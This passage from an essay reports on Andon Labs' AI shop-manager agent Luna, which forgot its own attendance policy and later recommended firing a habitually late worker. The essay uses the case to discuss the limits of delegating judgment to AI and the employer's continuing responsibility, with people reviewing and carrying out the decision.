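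Andon Labs gave an AI agent a task that is much harder to turn into a test. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave $100,000 to an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit. According to Fortune (2026), the company's shops and cafés have no human decision-makers, and agents post job listings, interview applicants by phone and make offers.

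In August, Luna dismissed an employee for the first time. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but forgot it, and responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

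A program can count late arrivals, but it can't determine what a manager should do about them. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human manager would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. That might have been better for profit, which the shop hadn't made by August, but it might also have worried the other employees or been unfair if the training had been about to work. The only goal in Luna's instruction was profit, and reasonable people would disagree about how much fairness and the other employees' concerns should count. In a migration, the owner settles most such questions in advance by asking for the new system to behave like the old one.

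People would have had to be involved in the dismissal even if Luna had remembered its policy. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. A more capable agent might write a better recommendation, but the company would still be responsible for the dismissal.
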